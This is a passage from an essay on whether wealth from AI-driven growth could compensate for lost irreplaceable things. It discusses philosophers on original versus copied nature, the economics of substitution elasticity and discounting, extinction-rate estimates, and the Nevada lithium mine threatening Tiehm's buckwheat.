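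The planner Martin Krieger had taken nearly the opposite view in a 1973 article in *Science*, "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" He thought people learn to want rare, untouched places, and that planners could teach them to enjoy artificial ones that would be cheaper and open to more visitors. He guessed that very little was wrong with plastic trees. Cameron (2007), in *What is wrong with plastic trees?*, describes Krieger as looking for a middle ground between conservationists, who compared the costs and benefits of different uses of nature, and preservationists, who would protect wilderness whatever it cost. Krieger also stressed that people had already shaped much of what visitors take for nature.

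Elliot can accept much of this, since he treats naturalness as a matter of degree, and by his definition most farmland has very little of it. Krieger's point about learned tastes is harder to answer. If people learned to love wilderness, later generations could learn to love copies of it, and the copies would give them everything they asked for. Elliot would say they had been short-changed, like John. But John wanted wilderness and did not get it, whereas these people might never have wanted it.

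Another objection concerns the comparison with art. A forged Vermeer misleads people about what Vermeer achieved, whereas a forest has no artist. Elliot agrees that nature is not a work of art, but argues that people's judgments of it still depend on what they know about it. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, a tall eucalypt, for its straight, evenly spaced trunks. When he learned that somebody had planted it to replace a forest lost to fire, he saw it differently and valued it less. The story doesn't quite support his conclusion, because the planted trees were not a perfect copy. They were all the same size, so an expert would have known at once that they had been planted.

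Elliot advises environmentalists to argue first that restoration projects do not work, since that should persuade people with very different values. This was good advice in 1982, but it would become weaker as technology improved. If a civilisation could rebuild a forest in every detail, environmentalists would have only his argument about origins left.

Elliot's examples show that many people care where things come from, but not that they are right to. The philosopher Don Mannison accused him of inferring that something has value from the fact that people value it, and Elliot (1983), in *The Value of Wild Nature*, denied having argued this way. The gap in Elliot's argument matters less for the accumulate-first plan than it would elsewhere, because the plan is meant to give people what they will want on reflection. If they would still care about origins after reflecting, a world of copies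 would leave them without something they wanted, even if no fact about value outside their own minds made them right to care.

Scoville (2013), in *Historical Environmental Values*, borrows a distinction from three other philosophers. On an *end-state* view, a forest is valuable because it has properties such as complexity and diversity. On a *historical* view, its value also depends on how it came to be there. A perfect copy would have everything that matters on the end-state view, but it would lack the original's history. If people felled a forest to make room for factories and later rebuilt it, the felling would be part of the new forest's history, and some visitors might find that hard to forget.

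Elliot claims only that the company has not given back everything it took. He does not claim that a restored forest is worthless or that the value of origins always outweighs other values. Birds would nest in the forest, and walkers would find shade and quiet. By his standards, a perfect copy would lack little of the original's value if it replaced a field that farmers had ploughed for a thousand years, but it might lack a lot if it replaced one of the last forests that nobody had ever logged.

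### Keeping a thing when something better could take its place

In Elliot's examples, the copy is worth less than the original. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, made a bolder claim: people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when its replacement would be worth more. Cohen was a Marxist, and his conservatism was about conserving valuable things rather than party politics. He thought that if you cheerfully destroy a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly finer one, you treat the first statue as a mere container for beauty. He would have said the same about scraping down even a five-minute-old picture to reuse its pigment.

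Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it has. Something has *personal value* for you because of your relation to it. Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his career, though it became dingy and was no longer square. He would have hated to lose it even if offered another of exactly the same shape and colour, but he did not expect anyone else to care. Something has *particular value* because it is that particular valuable thing. Everyone has a reason to preserve a fine statue, including people who have never seen it.

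This difference matters over long periods. Personal value lasts only as long as the people who have the relation, so most of the personal value in today's streets and gardens will be gone in two centuries, whatever AIs do. Particular value does not depend on anyone's attachments, so Cohen's principle already covers an undiscovered beetle if it is valuable in itself.

The principle gives people a reason to keep a forest while it is standing and to regret its loss once it has gone, but no reason to build a copy. If they build one anyway and it is a good forest, they have a reason to keep it, because it is now an existing thing of value. On Cohen's view, therefore, learning to make perfect copies of forests does not give a civilisation permission to fell the originals.

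Cohen admitted that conservatism of this kind is an "expensive taste", because people who keep what they have give up the chance of something better. He did not work out how much they should give up. He asks readers not to expect him to weigh his conservative truth against others that conflict with it, in a passage that *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes and partly disagrees with. That is reasonable in an essay that sets out to show that there is a reason to conserve, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to spare 10% of the land or 99%.

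Consequentialists who count only total value deny that Cohen's reason exists. If the new statue is better, and nobody's grief over the old one outweighs the difference, they would make the swap and regret nothing. They can still cite ordinary reasons for preserving things, such as visitors' pleasure and the distress that destruction would cause. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argued that such reasons account for most of the appeals to irreplaceability that people find persuasive. But he thought that utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total welfare, could not in principle treat a thing's history as a reason to keep it. Katz (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Preservation*, objected that even successful utilitarian arguments protect nature only as long as protecting it suits people.

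For a utilitarian, a perfect copy that gives everyone the same experiences fully compensates for the loss of a forest. So does a different forest that makes people and animals equally happy. But a consequentialist does not have to be a utilitarian. She could agree with Elliot that an untouched history is valuable in itself, and include that value in the total. She would then count a copied forest as worth less than the original, but would still cut down the original if factories on the site produced enough other value. Unlike Cohen, she thinks that once she has counted all the value, there is no further reason to keep the forest.

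### Why being unique is not enough

Cohen's principle may protect too much, since every object is unique. No other umbrella has been to exactly the same places as yours. Yet if someone steals it, you want another umbrella, and once you have one you no longer regret the loss.

Matthes therefore proposes a stricter test. A thing is irreplaceable in a way that matters only if no plausible substitute would be valuable *in the same way*. A new umbrella keeps the rain off just as the old one did, so the old one was replaceable, even though it had its own history. Matthes imagines a man who treats everything he has ever handled as a relic. The man is right that these objects all have different histories, but wrong to conclude that they therefore differ in value.

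Cohen tried to limit his principle to things with intrinsic value, meaning value in themselves and not only as tools. Matthes replies that this still covers too much. If a child steals the wild flowers you picked and you pick another handful just as beautiful, you have lost nothing worth regretting, even though each stolen flower was beautiful in itself. Matthes also asks why a particular beautiful thing should have this extra value when a particular umbrella does not. The only answer he can find is that this limit gives the results people already believed in.

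The limit also leaves some things out. An ugly bracelet from a friend has no beauty to protect, but its owner may treasure it for its own sake. Cohen could count that as personal value, but this would not cover antiquities, which people value for their history without any personal connection to them.

Matthes thinks that an object's history matters because it connects people with a past they cannot visit. The desk on which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was in the room in 1776, and no later skill can give a copy that history. The history also has to be significant. People have no reason to care about a piece of lint just because it survived the Great Fire of London.

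Several things can offer the same connection, however. If you value a guitar because Jimi Hendrix played it, any guitar he played will do, but if you value it because he played it at Woodstock, presumably only one will. Matthes imagines a world in which objects sometimes split in two like cells. If your grandfather's ring split, both rings would have been on his finger, so you could give up either, though each would still connect you with him. A copy made in a factory from a scan would not offer that connection, because it would never have been near your grandfather.

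Conversely, if only one umbrella were left in the world and nobody could make more, Matthes would call it irreplaceable, although it would still be only a tool. It is clearer to call its loss irreversible, because a new umbrella would do just as well if anybody could make one. Civilisations with very advanced manufacturing would have few losses of this sort.

On Matthes's account, perfect copies would not make up for the loss of historical things, but people would not have to keep every historical thing. If a museum loses one of forty coins from the same mint and period, the other thirty-nine may offer the same connection with the past. The loss can still be bad, just as it would be bad to burn one of two equally good Warhol prints, but it is much smaller than losing the last coin. This makes protection look more manageable, because AI systems could keep some of each kind of thing and use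 the rest.

To follow that instruction, the AIs would need to know what the kinds are. They would treat "a guitar that Hendrix played" differently from "the guitar that Hendrix played at Woodstock", and "a stretch of old rainforest" differently from "the valley where these people buried their ancestors". Their owners would have to draw many such distinctions before working out what they value. Until then, it is safer to define the kinds narrowly and keep more than turns out to be necessary.

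Calling something irreplaceable does not show how much it matters. In 1944, the British politician Harold Nicolson wrote that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant the death of his sons, reasoning that irreplaceable things matter more than replaceable ones. Matthes finds this view distasteful, partly because it implies that Nicolson's sons were replaceable.

### Whether this is only a bias towards what exists

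In 1985, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers were furious, and the company soon brought back the original. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this story to introduce *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it already exists. In experiments on this bias, researchers give two groups the same options but tell one group that a certain option is already in place. People in that group choose it more often than people in the other group.

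The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* applies this finding to Cohen. It grants that his principle is extremely intuitive, but treats it as status quo bias turned into a theory. On this view, philosophers feel a duty to preserve things like statues because they, like other people, are biased toward keeping what they already have.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the *Reversal Test* to check such cases. If someone opposes a technology that would make people more intelligent, the test is to ask whether she would like people to be less intelligent. If she opposes that too, she seems to believe that human intelligence is already at its best level, which would be a surprising coincidence. She may have a good explanation, such as the difficulty of changing over or uncertainty about the results. If she has none, Bostrom and Ord suspect an irrational bias.

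Nebel argues that Cohen's principle can provide a good explanation. A change in either direction might destroy existing things of value, such as present ways of life, and if Cohen is right, that is a reason against either change. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job could love the new children and still have good reason to wish the first ones had lived, and few people would call that a bias. Nebel thinks valuing a thing can be like loving a person in this way. He calls this argument only a partial rescue, since the reason to preserve what exists may be weaker than the reasons for change.

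Nebel shows that some preferences for the status quo are rational if Cohen's principle is true, but he says he has offered no new argument that it is true. A critic can still suspect that people find the principle convincing only because they have status quo bias. Job's case is also unusually strong because his children, unlike a statue, had lives of their own to lose.

Some preferences for originals cannot come from a bias towards what exists, because the original no longer exists. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* has been lost for many centuries. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that scholars discover a fake version written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, which has some value of its own. He thinks they would have reason to exchange it for Aristotle's book if they could. Most readers will probably agree, even though only the fake still exists. This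 supports Elliot's view that origins matter, although curiosity about what Aristotle thought must account for part of the preference. The example is awkward for Cohen, whose principle gives people a reason to keep the fake but no reason to recover the original.

Nebel raises other difficulties for a principle that protects everything of value. Nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. And if you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is just as good in the same way, it is hard to see what you should regret, even though each dress was worth having for its own sake. This is close to Matthes's point about Hendrix's guitars.

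He compares Cohen's view with two others. Samuel Scheffler holds that people have reason to preserve a thing worth valuing if they do value it. This kind of valuing involves attachment, and Scheffler thinks nobody can be attached to a thing that does not exist yet. His view explains why people may refuse to trade a forest they know for a better one they have only read about. But it gives no such reason to protect the undiscovered beetle. And if the forest is gone and the people who loved it have died, their great-grandchildren may be attached to the copy.

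Nebel's own proposal covers valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and bases the reason to preserve them on concern for their good. People plainly qualify, as do many animals, but paintings and mountains seem not to. If he is right, his kind of conservatism gives no reason to object to replacing an empty landscape with a perfect copy, but a copy of a forest and its animals would not make up for the animals that died when the original was destroyed. His proposal allows for other reasons to care about landscapes, including Elliot's.

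### What people would want after living with copies

If people's preferences depend on what exists, then what disappears while wealth accumulates will also affect what they choose afterwards. In the model that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used to explain status quo bias, a person who has a mug prefers it to a bar of chocolate, but would prefer the chocolate if they had that instead. Nebel argues that this pattern can be rational if existing things of value deserve some loyalty. Before the old forest is felled, people might rationally prefer it to a copy. Two centuries later, their descendants might rationally prefer keeping the copy to tearing it up and starting again.

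The descendants' contentment would not prove that nothing had been lost. The economist Amartya Sen described beggars and dominated wives who adapt their wishes to what they can get and may end up wanting no better. Nebel thinks these preferences are irrational because of what domination is like, however sincerely people hold them. A preference for a copied forest is much less bad, and people who grew up with the copy might simply have different tastes. To tell whether they did or had merely adapted to the loss, they would have to know what the old forest had been like and ask themselves whether they would have wanted it. They could do that only if somebody had kept a good record or left some of the old forest standing.

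## How growing wealth changes the value of what is lost

The people who inherit a copied forest, or no forest at all, may be a thousand times richer than the people who felled the original. Many environmental economists expect this wealth to make them mind the loss more, for reasons John Krutilla set out in his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered".

Krutilla worked at Resources for the Future, an American research institute. Banzhaf, an economist who has written a history of Krutilla's ideas, traces the article partly to a 1963 book by Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, which found that the costs of food and raw materials had not risen over time because people kept finding new materials and better techniques. Krutilla concluded that conservationists no longer had to worry mainly about running out of copper or coal. Technology could make manufactured goods cheaper and more plentiful, but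 it could not make another Grand Canyon. As people grew richer and wanted more of both, natural wonders would therefore become more valuable relative to manufactured goods.

He also counted the value to people who would never visit. For many of them, he wrote, the survival of a unique landscape was "a significant part of the real income" they enjoyed, even if no money changed hands. Because a dam or a mine could not be undone, building early also meant giving up the chance to learn more before deciding.

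In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) applied the argument to a gorge on the Snake River where power companies wanted another dam. A household gets the same use from a kilowatt-hour whether it comes from falling water, coal or uranium, so the dam was worth only what it would save compared with the cheapest alternative. That saving would shrink as steam plants improved, and the cost of their power had already been falling by about 4.5% a year for two decades. Meanwhile, more and richer visitors would want to see the canyon, which nobody could replace.

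According to Banzhaf, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) found that preserving the canyon was justified if the preserved canyon was worth at least $52,000 to $147,000 in the first year, depending on how fast the trends ran. The best estimates of its value for recreation alone were several times higher. Congress protected the canyon in 1975.

If AI makes manufactured goods much cheaper, the gap that Krutilla described should widen much faster. But a widening gap does not by itself show that wealth cannot make up for a lost canyon. Old wine also rises in price, but people who cannot get any are usually content with something else.

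### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists disagree about what one generation owes the next. On the *weak* view of sustainability, each generation should pass on at least as much total wealth as it received, counting factories, knowledge and nature together. It may clear a forest if it leaves behind machines and schools worth at least as much. On the *strong* view, it must also preserve nature itself, or at least the parts that nothing else can replace.

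Nature can be hard to replace in production as well as in enjoyment. *Discounting in the presence of scarce ecosystem services* considers an economy that needs natural services, such as clean water for industry, to make its goods. If machines cannot easily replace these services and their supply grows slowly, consumption also grows more slowly. The accumulate-first plan assumes that no such shortage stops AI-driven growth. Even if that assumption is right, people may still lose parts of nature that they value directly, a problem economists usually study with a two-good model.

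### Two goods, one of which nobody can make

Let *C* be the amount of manufactured goods that people consume, and *E* the amount of irreplaceable things that survive. Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, used a standard formula to combine two such goods, with *E* standing for the quality of the environment. In its simplest form, welfare is

[(1 − *g*)*C*^((*s*−1)/*s*) + *gE*^((*s*−1)/*s*)]^(*s*/(*s*−1)).

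The weight *g* reflects how much people care about *E* at the start. The *elasticity of substitution*, *s*, describes how easily one good can replace the other. If people could buy both goods and the price of *E* rose by 1% relative to the price of *C*, they would buy *s*% less *E* relative to *C*. When *s* is low, they would buy almost as much *E* relative to *C* as before, because *C* is a poor substitute for it.

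The price of *E* is the amount of *C* that people would give up for a little more of it. To see how this price changes with growth, one can read the definition of *s* backwards. If *C* grows by 1% and nobody can make more of *E*, people have to make do with 1% less of *E* per unit of *C*. They would choose that mix in a shop only if the price of *E* had risen by about 1/*s*%. The price of *E* therefore grows each year at a rate of

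(growth of *C* − growth of *E*)/*s*.

If consumption grows by 2.5% a year, *E* stays constant and *s* is 0.5, the price rises by 5% a year.

Now take *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1, and let both goods start at 1. The formula becomes

welfare = 1/(0.9/*C* + 0.1/*E*),

so welfare also starts at 1. If half of *E* disappears, people need 12.5% more consumption to be as well off as before. If 80% disappears, they need 80% more. If 90% disappears, the term 0.1/*E* alone equals 1, and no amount of consumption is enough. The table compares this with two higher elasticities, using the same weight.

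| Share of *E* lost | Extra consumption needed if *s* = 0.5 | If *s* = 1 | If *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| 90% | No amount is enough | 29% | 16% |
| 100% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | 23% |

If *s* is above 1, enough wealth can make up for any loss, including the loss of everything in *E*. If *s* is exactly 1, enough wealth can make up for any loss except a total one. If *s* is below 1, no amount of wealth can make up for some partial losses. People who believe in weak sustainability in effect assume that *s* is high, and those who believe in strong sustainability assume that it is low.

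### The same loss in a richer society

Suppose consumption grows a thousandfold while *E* stays at 1. With *s* = 0.5, welfare rises from 1 to 9.9. If half of *E* then disappears, welfare falls to 5.0. At the start, the same loss would have cut welfare by only 9%, and an eighth more consumption would have made up for it. The richer society can't make up for the loss, because with half of *E* gone, welfare never goes above 5, however much consumption grows.

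The rich society is still far better off than the poor one was, with welfare of about 5 rather than 1. But that isn't enough to justify the accumulate-first plan, because people could have grown rich in a way that spared more of *E*. In this example, a society that grew only ninefold and kept all of *E* would be about as well off as one that grew a thousandfold and lost half of it, so the extra hundredfold growth would only make up for the loss.

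If 90% of *E* disappears during the growth, welfare ends at 0.999, slightly below where it started, so even the first standard is not met. Hoel and Sterner prove more generally that if *s* is below 1 and *E* keeps shrinking at a steady rate, welfare falls in the long run, however fast consumption grows.

These figures depend on the scale used to measure welfare, so they do not show that the rich society is exactly half as well off after its loss. The argument relies only on the amounts of consumption needed to compensate people, which do not depend on the scale.

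With *s* = 2, by contrast, halving *E* cuts the welfare of the poor society by 6% and that of the rich society by only 0.2%. The price of *E* has still risen about thirtyfold, as Krutilla would have predicted, but incomes have risen a thousandfold. People would pay more for a forest than their ancestors did, but its loss would matter less to them relative to everything else they have. A rising price is therefore weak evidence that wealth cannot compensate for the loss of a good. A price that rises faster than income is stronger evidence, and this happens only if *s* is below 1.

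Hoel and Sterner worked out how quickly this could happen with ordinary economic growth. They started with people who would spend 10% of their budget on the environment if they could buy it in a shop. With *s* = 0.5 and consumption growing by 2.5% a year, that share reached 50% after 90 years and 90% after 180. The share reaches 50% once consumption has grown about ninefold, and 90% once it has grown about 81-fold. If consumption doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might, the share would reach 50% in a little over three years and 90% in a little over six.

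### Why economists have undercounted distant losses

When economists compare costs and benefits in different years, they usually *discount* the later ones, because they expect people in the future to be richer and because present money can earn a return. At 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts for less than $1 today. Environmentalists have long objected that discounting makes almost any distant catastrophe look insignificant.

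Hoel and Sterner still discount future losses, but they also account for the rising price of nature. If a wetland's value rises 5% a year, discounting at 5% cancels the increase, so losing it in 2126 counts about as much as losing it today. In their main example, the usual method discounts all goods by 4.75% a year. With their correction, the rate for environmental losses starts at −0.1% and climbs slowly towards 1%. They also tried values of *s* up to 1.5 and found a lower rate than the usual one in every case. When an AI weighs a forest against a factory, the choice between these methods could affect the result more than any other input.

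The same correction changed an argument about climate policy. In 2006, the Stern Review, a report for the British government, recommended deep early cuts in emissions. Critics replied that its case depended on an unusually low discount rate. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) argued that rising prices for scarce natural goods could justify the same conclusions without a low rate. It used DICE, a model of the climate and the economy by William Nordhaus, one of the Stern Review's critics. The standard version of DICE treats nature and manufactured goods as perfect substitutes, but Sterner and Persson set the elasticity of substitution between them to 0.5.

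That figure was an assumption. Nobody had measured *s*, and the most alarming results in this literature depend on it. Hoel and Sterner also assumed a value, and they admit that it is hard to say what values are reasonable. They suggest something between 0.5 and 1, and add that if *s* were above 1, people would hardly need to worry about the environment.

### What people will pay

Researchers can estimate *s* by comparing what richer and poorer people will pay for nature. In the model, if *E* stays the same and incomes rise by 1%, the amount people will pay for a little more of *E* rises by 1/*s*%. So if someone with twice the income would pay four times as much to protect a forest, *s* is 0.5. If she would pay only 40% more, *s* is about 2. Most of nature has no market price, so researchers ask people in surveys what they would pay, or look at how much more people pay for houses near parks,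 how far they travel to see a lake or what they give to charity.

*Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) reports that in such studies a 1% rise in income raises willingness to pay by roughly 0.4 to 0.8%. This implies an elasticity of substitution between 1.25 and 2.5. Some experts have judged that willingness to pay rises by as much as 2%, which implies an elasticity of 0.5. The paper recommends that governments assume a rise of 1% as a compromise.

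Even this compromise would change official decisions a good deal, because most governments assume that people will pay no more for nature as they grow richer. Drupp and colleagues consider a natural service whose supply stays constant for a century while incomes grow by 2% a year. With a discount rate of 2%, their correction raises the service's present value by 131%. If the service declined as fast as populations of threatened species have, the increase would be more than 180%. If it declined as fast as the Living Planet Index, which tracks wild animal populations and has fallen much more steeply, the increase would be more than 1,200%.

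But the studies are mildly encouraging for the accumulate-first plan. Suppose willingness to pay rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, which is in the middle of the measured range. A society a thousand times richer would then pay about 63 times as much for a little more nature. As a share of income, that is about a sixteenth of what people would pay now. If the experts' figure of 2% is right, the richer society would pay a million times as much. Evidence from behaviour and surveys supports the lower figure, so anyone who thinks the losses would be beyond compensation has to explain why that evidence is a poor guide.

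One possible reason is that *s* may fall as nature becomes scarcer. People need some minimum of clean water and food, and no other good can replace that minimum. Economists who assumed that 15% of today's natural services meet such needs estimated an average elasticity of about 2 today, falling to about 1.6 after 150 years and 0.7 after 300 if current trends continue. These dates depend on the assumed 15%, so they are unreliable. The direction of the change seems plausible for basic needs, but less so for things people can live without, such as songbirds.

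### Where the surveys are weakest

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that surveys asking people to put a dollar value on nature demand too much of them. Most people have never thought about how much a clean estuary is worth to them, so they work out an answer on the spot, and how the question is asked can influence it.

Asking what people would pay also limits how strongly they can object. Someone with $1,000 to spare can offer at most $1,000 to save a forest, even if no sum would persuade her to give it up. The accumulate-first plan promises to compensate people for what they lose, so asking how much they would accept would be more relevant. Some people would refuse any amount. A few of them might be bargaining or protesting, but others might mean it, and there is no good way to include their answers in an average.

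Most studies also concern small changes, such as a slightly larger park or a slightly cleaner river. The first row of the table above shows why these reveal little about large losses. When 1% of *E* disappears, people need 0.11% more consumption whether *s* is 0.5 or 2. The two values of *s* give clearly different answers only when much of *E* has gone. Comparing rich and poor people avoids this problem in the model, but only if people a thousand times richer would follow the same pattern as people, say, five times richer.

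Studies that compare richer and poorer families may make nature look easier to replace than it would be if everyone became rich together. A rich family today can buy a house by a lake and fly to a national park, so it may not pay much more than its poorer neighbours to protect the woods at the edge of town. A whole society can't escape scarcity this way, because everyone would want the house by the lake and there would be no more lakes than before.

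*E* is also a single number for many different things. An average elasticity of 2 might cover both a pleasant office view, which a good picture could partly replace, and a sacred river, which nothing could replace. As people grow richer, things with good substitutes matter less to them and things without any matter more, so an average from today's surveys becomes a worse guide. Estimates of *s* also depend on what one counts. Halving a forest's area is a different loss from halving the number of species in it, so an estimate for one does not apply to the other.

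Treating everything irreplaceable as a single good can also exaggerate the danger. In the example with *s* = 0.5, people lose half of everything irreplaceable at once. A real loss is more likely to be one valley or one kind of frog, and other valleys and frogs may partly make up for it even if no manufactured good would. A rich society would have more trouble if many such losses happened together, since each one removes a possible substitute for the others.

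Technology may also change *s*. Krutilla and Cicchetti expected new inventions to provide more substitutes for power from a dam than for a wild canyon, and in 1972 that was clearly right. But a civilisation a thousand times richer could probably build a simulated canyon with wind, the smell of pines and no crowds. Someone who wants a quiet afternoon outdoors might like it as much as the real one, and for her *s* would be high. The simulation would not help those of Krutilla's conservationists who never planned to visit and just wanted the canyon to exist. They would be in the position of Elliot's John, except that they would know they were getting a copy. The model does not distinguish between these two groups, but a society that contains both could compensate the visitors fully and the others hardly at all.

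## Species and ecosystems

Wild species are probably the irreplaceable things that people have counted most carefully, but the count leaves out most of them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and conservation groups, publishes a Red List of species and their risk of extinction. The December 2026 update covered more than 180,000 species, and Infobae's *Los moluscos de agua dulce en peligro* (2026) reports that 50,633 of them, or 28%, were threatened. "Threatened" is a broad term, and a frog species whose numbers have fallen by 30% in three generations can qualify even if millions of the frogs remain.

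Biologists have confirmed far fewer extinctions. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja* (2026) reports 951 on the July list, including 83 species that have died out only in the wild.

The better-known figure of a million species at risk comes from a 2019 assessment by IPBES, an international body that advises governments on biodiversity. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) notes that such figures are approximations, whereas IUCN specialists assess species one at a time. IPBES started from an estimate of about 8 million animal and plant species, 5.5 million of them insects. If 10% of the insects and about 25% of the rest are threatened, the total is a little over a million. Roughly half of these are insects, most of them still unnamed.

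### How researchers estimate extinction rates

To compare groups of different sizes, researchers count extinctions per million species-years, where a species-year is one species existing for one year. There are about 11,000 species of birds, and about 160 have died out since 1500. Over 525 years, that comes to about 28 extinctions per million species-years.

To judge whether this is fast, researchers compare it with a natural rate inferred from fossils and DNA-based family trees. Pimm and colleagues (2014) put the natural rate at about 0.1, which would mean that birds have been dying out 280 times faster than normal. Ceballos and colleagues (2015) deliberately chose a high natural rate of 2, based on fossil mammals, which would reduce the figure for birds to 14 times. IPBES estimates that extinction is "at least tens to hundreds of times" faster than normal.

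Birds are also easier to watch than most animals. In the first global assessment of freshwater clams, mussels and snails, IUCN specialists found that about 4% were extinct, compared with 0.4% in other groups of freshwater animals, according to Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) extrapolated from land snails to all known species and concluded that 150,000 to 260,000 might have died out since 1500, at least 150 times the official count. A snail species often lives on a single island or hillside, so snails may be a poor guide to beetles or moths, but the Red List has surely missed many losses.

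Even bird extinctions are confirmed late. The slender-billed curlew's last confirmed sighting was in 1995, but IUCN did not declare it extinct until 2025. Down To Earth reports that three Australian bandicoot species were already extinct when specialists first assessed them. An IUCN coordinator quoted in Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct* explained that the number of species declared extinct each year jumps whenever somebody finishes a large study. That number is therefore a poor measure of how many species died out that year.

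Researchers often estimate future losses from the relation between a habitat's area and its number of species. The number of species is roughly proportional to the area raised to the power 0.25. If people clear half of a habitat, this formula implies that 16% of its species will eventually disappear. Clearing 90% would remove 44%, and clearing 99% would remove 68%.

He and Hubbell (2011) showed that this method tends to overestimate extinctions. A surveyor can add a species to a list after finding one individual, but clearing land wipes the species out only if it covers everywhere the species lives. However, a few survivors in a small patch of forest may be unable to sustain a population. Biologists call such delayed losses, which can take decades, an *extinction debt*.

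Saban and Wiens (2025) found that recorded extinctions in several groups, including plants and land vertebrates, peaked about a century ago and have since slowed. Many of the species lost earlier lived on islands and died out after sailors brought rats, cats and goats. The slowdown shows that forecasters cannot simply extend the old trend, but it is weak evidence about what will happen to animals now losing their habitat on continents.

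Biologists have described a little over 2 million species. One widely used estimate, by Mora and colleagues (2011), puts the total at 8.7 million, not counting bacteria and similar microbes, which would leave about three quarters unnamed. Biologists now describe about 16,000 new species a year, according to research cited by ABC Color, and at that pace the rest would take about 400 years. The Red List covers less than a tenth of named species, and specialists had too little information to judge the extinction risk of more than 20,000 of those they assessed. Many fungi and single-celled organisms do not qualify for assessment, according to Our World in Data's *Number of species evaluated for their level of extinction risk* (2026).

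Pimm and colleagues estimate the present extinction rate at about 100 extinctions per million species-years. With 8 million species, that would mean about 800 extinctions a year. Over the fifty years that people might spend deciding what they value, about 40,000 species would be lost, or half a percent of the total, even if AI-driven growth does no extra damage.

### What drives the losses

IPBES ranks changes in land and sea use as the leading cause of biodiversity loss, followed in order by direct exploitation (including hunting and fishing), climate change, pollution, and invasive species. In the oceans, fishing ranks first. A 2021 report from Chatham House, a British policy institute, listed farming as a threat to 24,000 of the 28,000 species then known to be at risk.

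A 2023 IPBES assessment found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions. Leaving land alone is therefore not enough to protect nature, because fences do not keep out fungi and keeping rats off an island takes continual work.

Computing is a minor cause, though it can matter locally. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an appeals board thought officials had probably broken environmental law by relying on a review for a solar plant when they approved the first data centre on federal land. If AI did make industry grow a hundredfold, much of the harm would come through the first cause on IPBES's list, as mines and solar farms took up land in addition to fields and pastures.

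### A wildflower on top of a lithium deposit

Tiehm's buckwheat is a plant a few inches tall with yellow flowers like pom-poms. It grows wild only on 10 acres in the Silver Peak Range in Nevada. The Australian company ioneer wants to mine lithium and boron there, at Rhyolite Ridge. It expects to supply enough lithium for about 400,000 electric cars a year for 77 years.

The US government listed the plant as endangered in 2022 and approved the mine in 2024. Conservation groups sued, but a federal judge ruled against them in March 2026. WTOP News' *Nevada lithium mine clears major hurdle despite conservationists’ worries for rare wildflower* (2026) describes the dispute. The company promises fences and buffer zones around the plants, but the mine would still take 4.9% of the 1.4 square miles the government has designated as critical habitat. That is about 44 acres, more than four times the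 area where the plants grow. Patrick Donnelly of the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued, calls the mine a "death blow" and doubts that fences will be enough.

The judge had to decide only whether officials had followed the law, not whether the flower would survive. She held that they had "rationally determined" that the mine was unlikely to jeopardise the species, as Bloomberg Government's *Nevada Lithium Mine Approval Survives Environmental Challenge* (2026) reports. When they announced their appeal, the groups claimed that numerous studies predicted extinction, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Seeks to Overturn Court Ruling Upholding Nevada Lithium Mine* (2026). Both sides have an interest in the answer, but a single unlucky event can badly harm a population this small. In 2020, rodents destroyed or damaged more than half of the plants.

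By late November 2026, construction of the mine had not started. The German investor article *ioneer Aktie* reports that the mine was expected to cost $1.68 billion, nearly $700 million more than its federal loan of $996 million. The company was still looking for a partner to cover the difference and had set no date for a final investment decision. The company expected the appeal court to rule in mid-2027.

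Wild Tiehm's buckwheat has no other source, but lithium from other mines is just as good. As with the Hells Canyon dam, the mine is therefore worth only what it saves over the next cheapest source, plus whatever Americans gain from a domestic supply. The saving may be small. One large investor withdrew in 2025 because the project did not make financial sense, and *ioneer Aktie* puts the company's stock-market value at about $180 million.

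Sparing every such place at once would be harder than sparing one. A manufacturer can easily do without one deposit while others are open, but an economy that doubled every year would soon create demand for them all. Ioneer's *U.S. District Court Upholds Federal Permit for Rhyolite Ridge Lithium-Boron Project* already lists semiconductors among the uses for the project's minerals.

### Returning a species from living animals

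Ioneer raises buckwheat seedlings in a greenhouse, so the plant might survive the loss of its last wild site. People have returned species that survived only in captivity to the wild. Hunters had killed the last wild Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, by the early 1970s, but zoos still had some. Their descendants now live wild in several countries, and Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* gives an estimate of more than 1,200 mature animals. In December 2026, IUCN moved the species to "near threatened".

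This took decades and the cooperation of several governments, but it required no advances in biology because the animals could still mate, carry their young and raise them. Once the last individual of a species has died, people have to find other ways to create embryos, carry them to term and raise the young.

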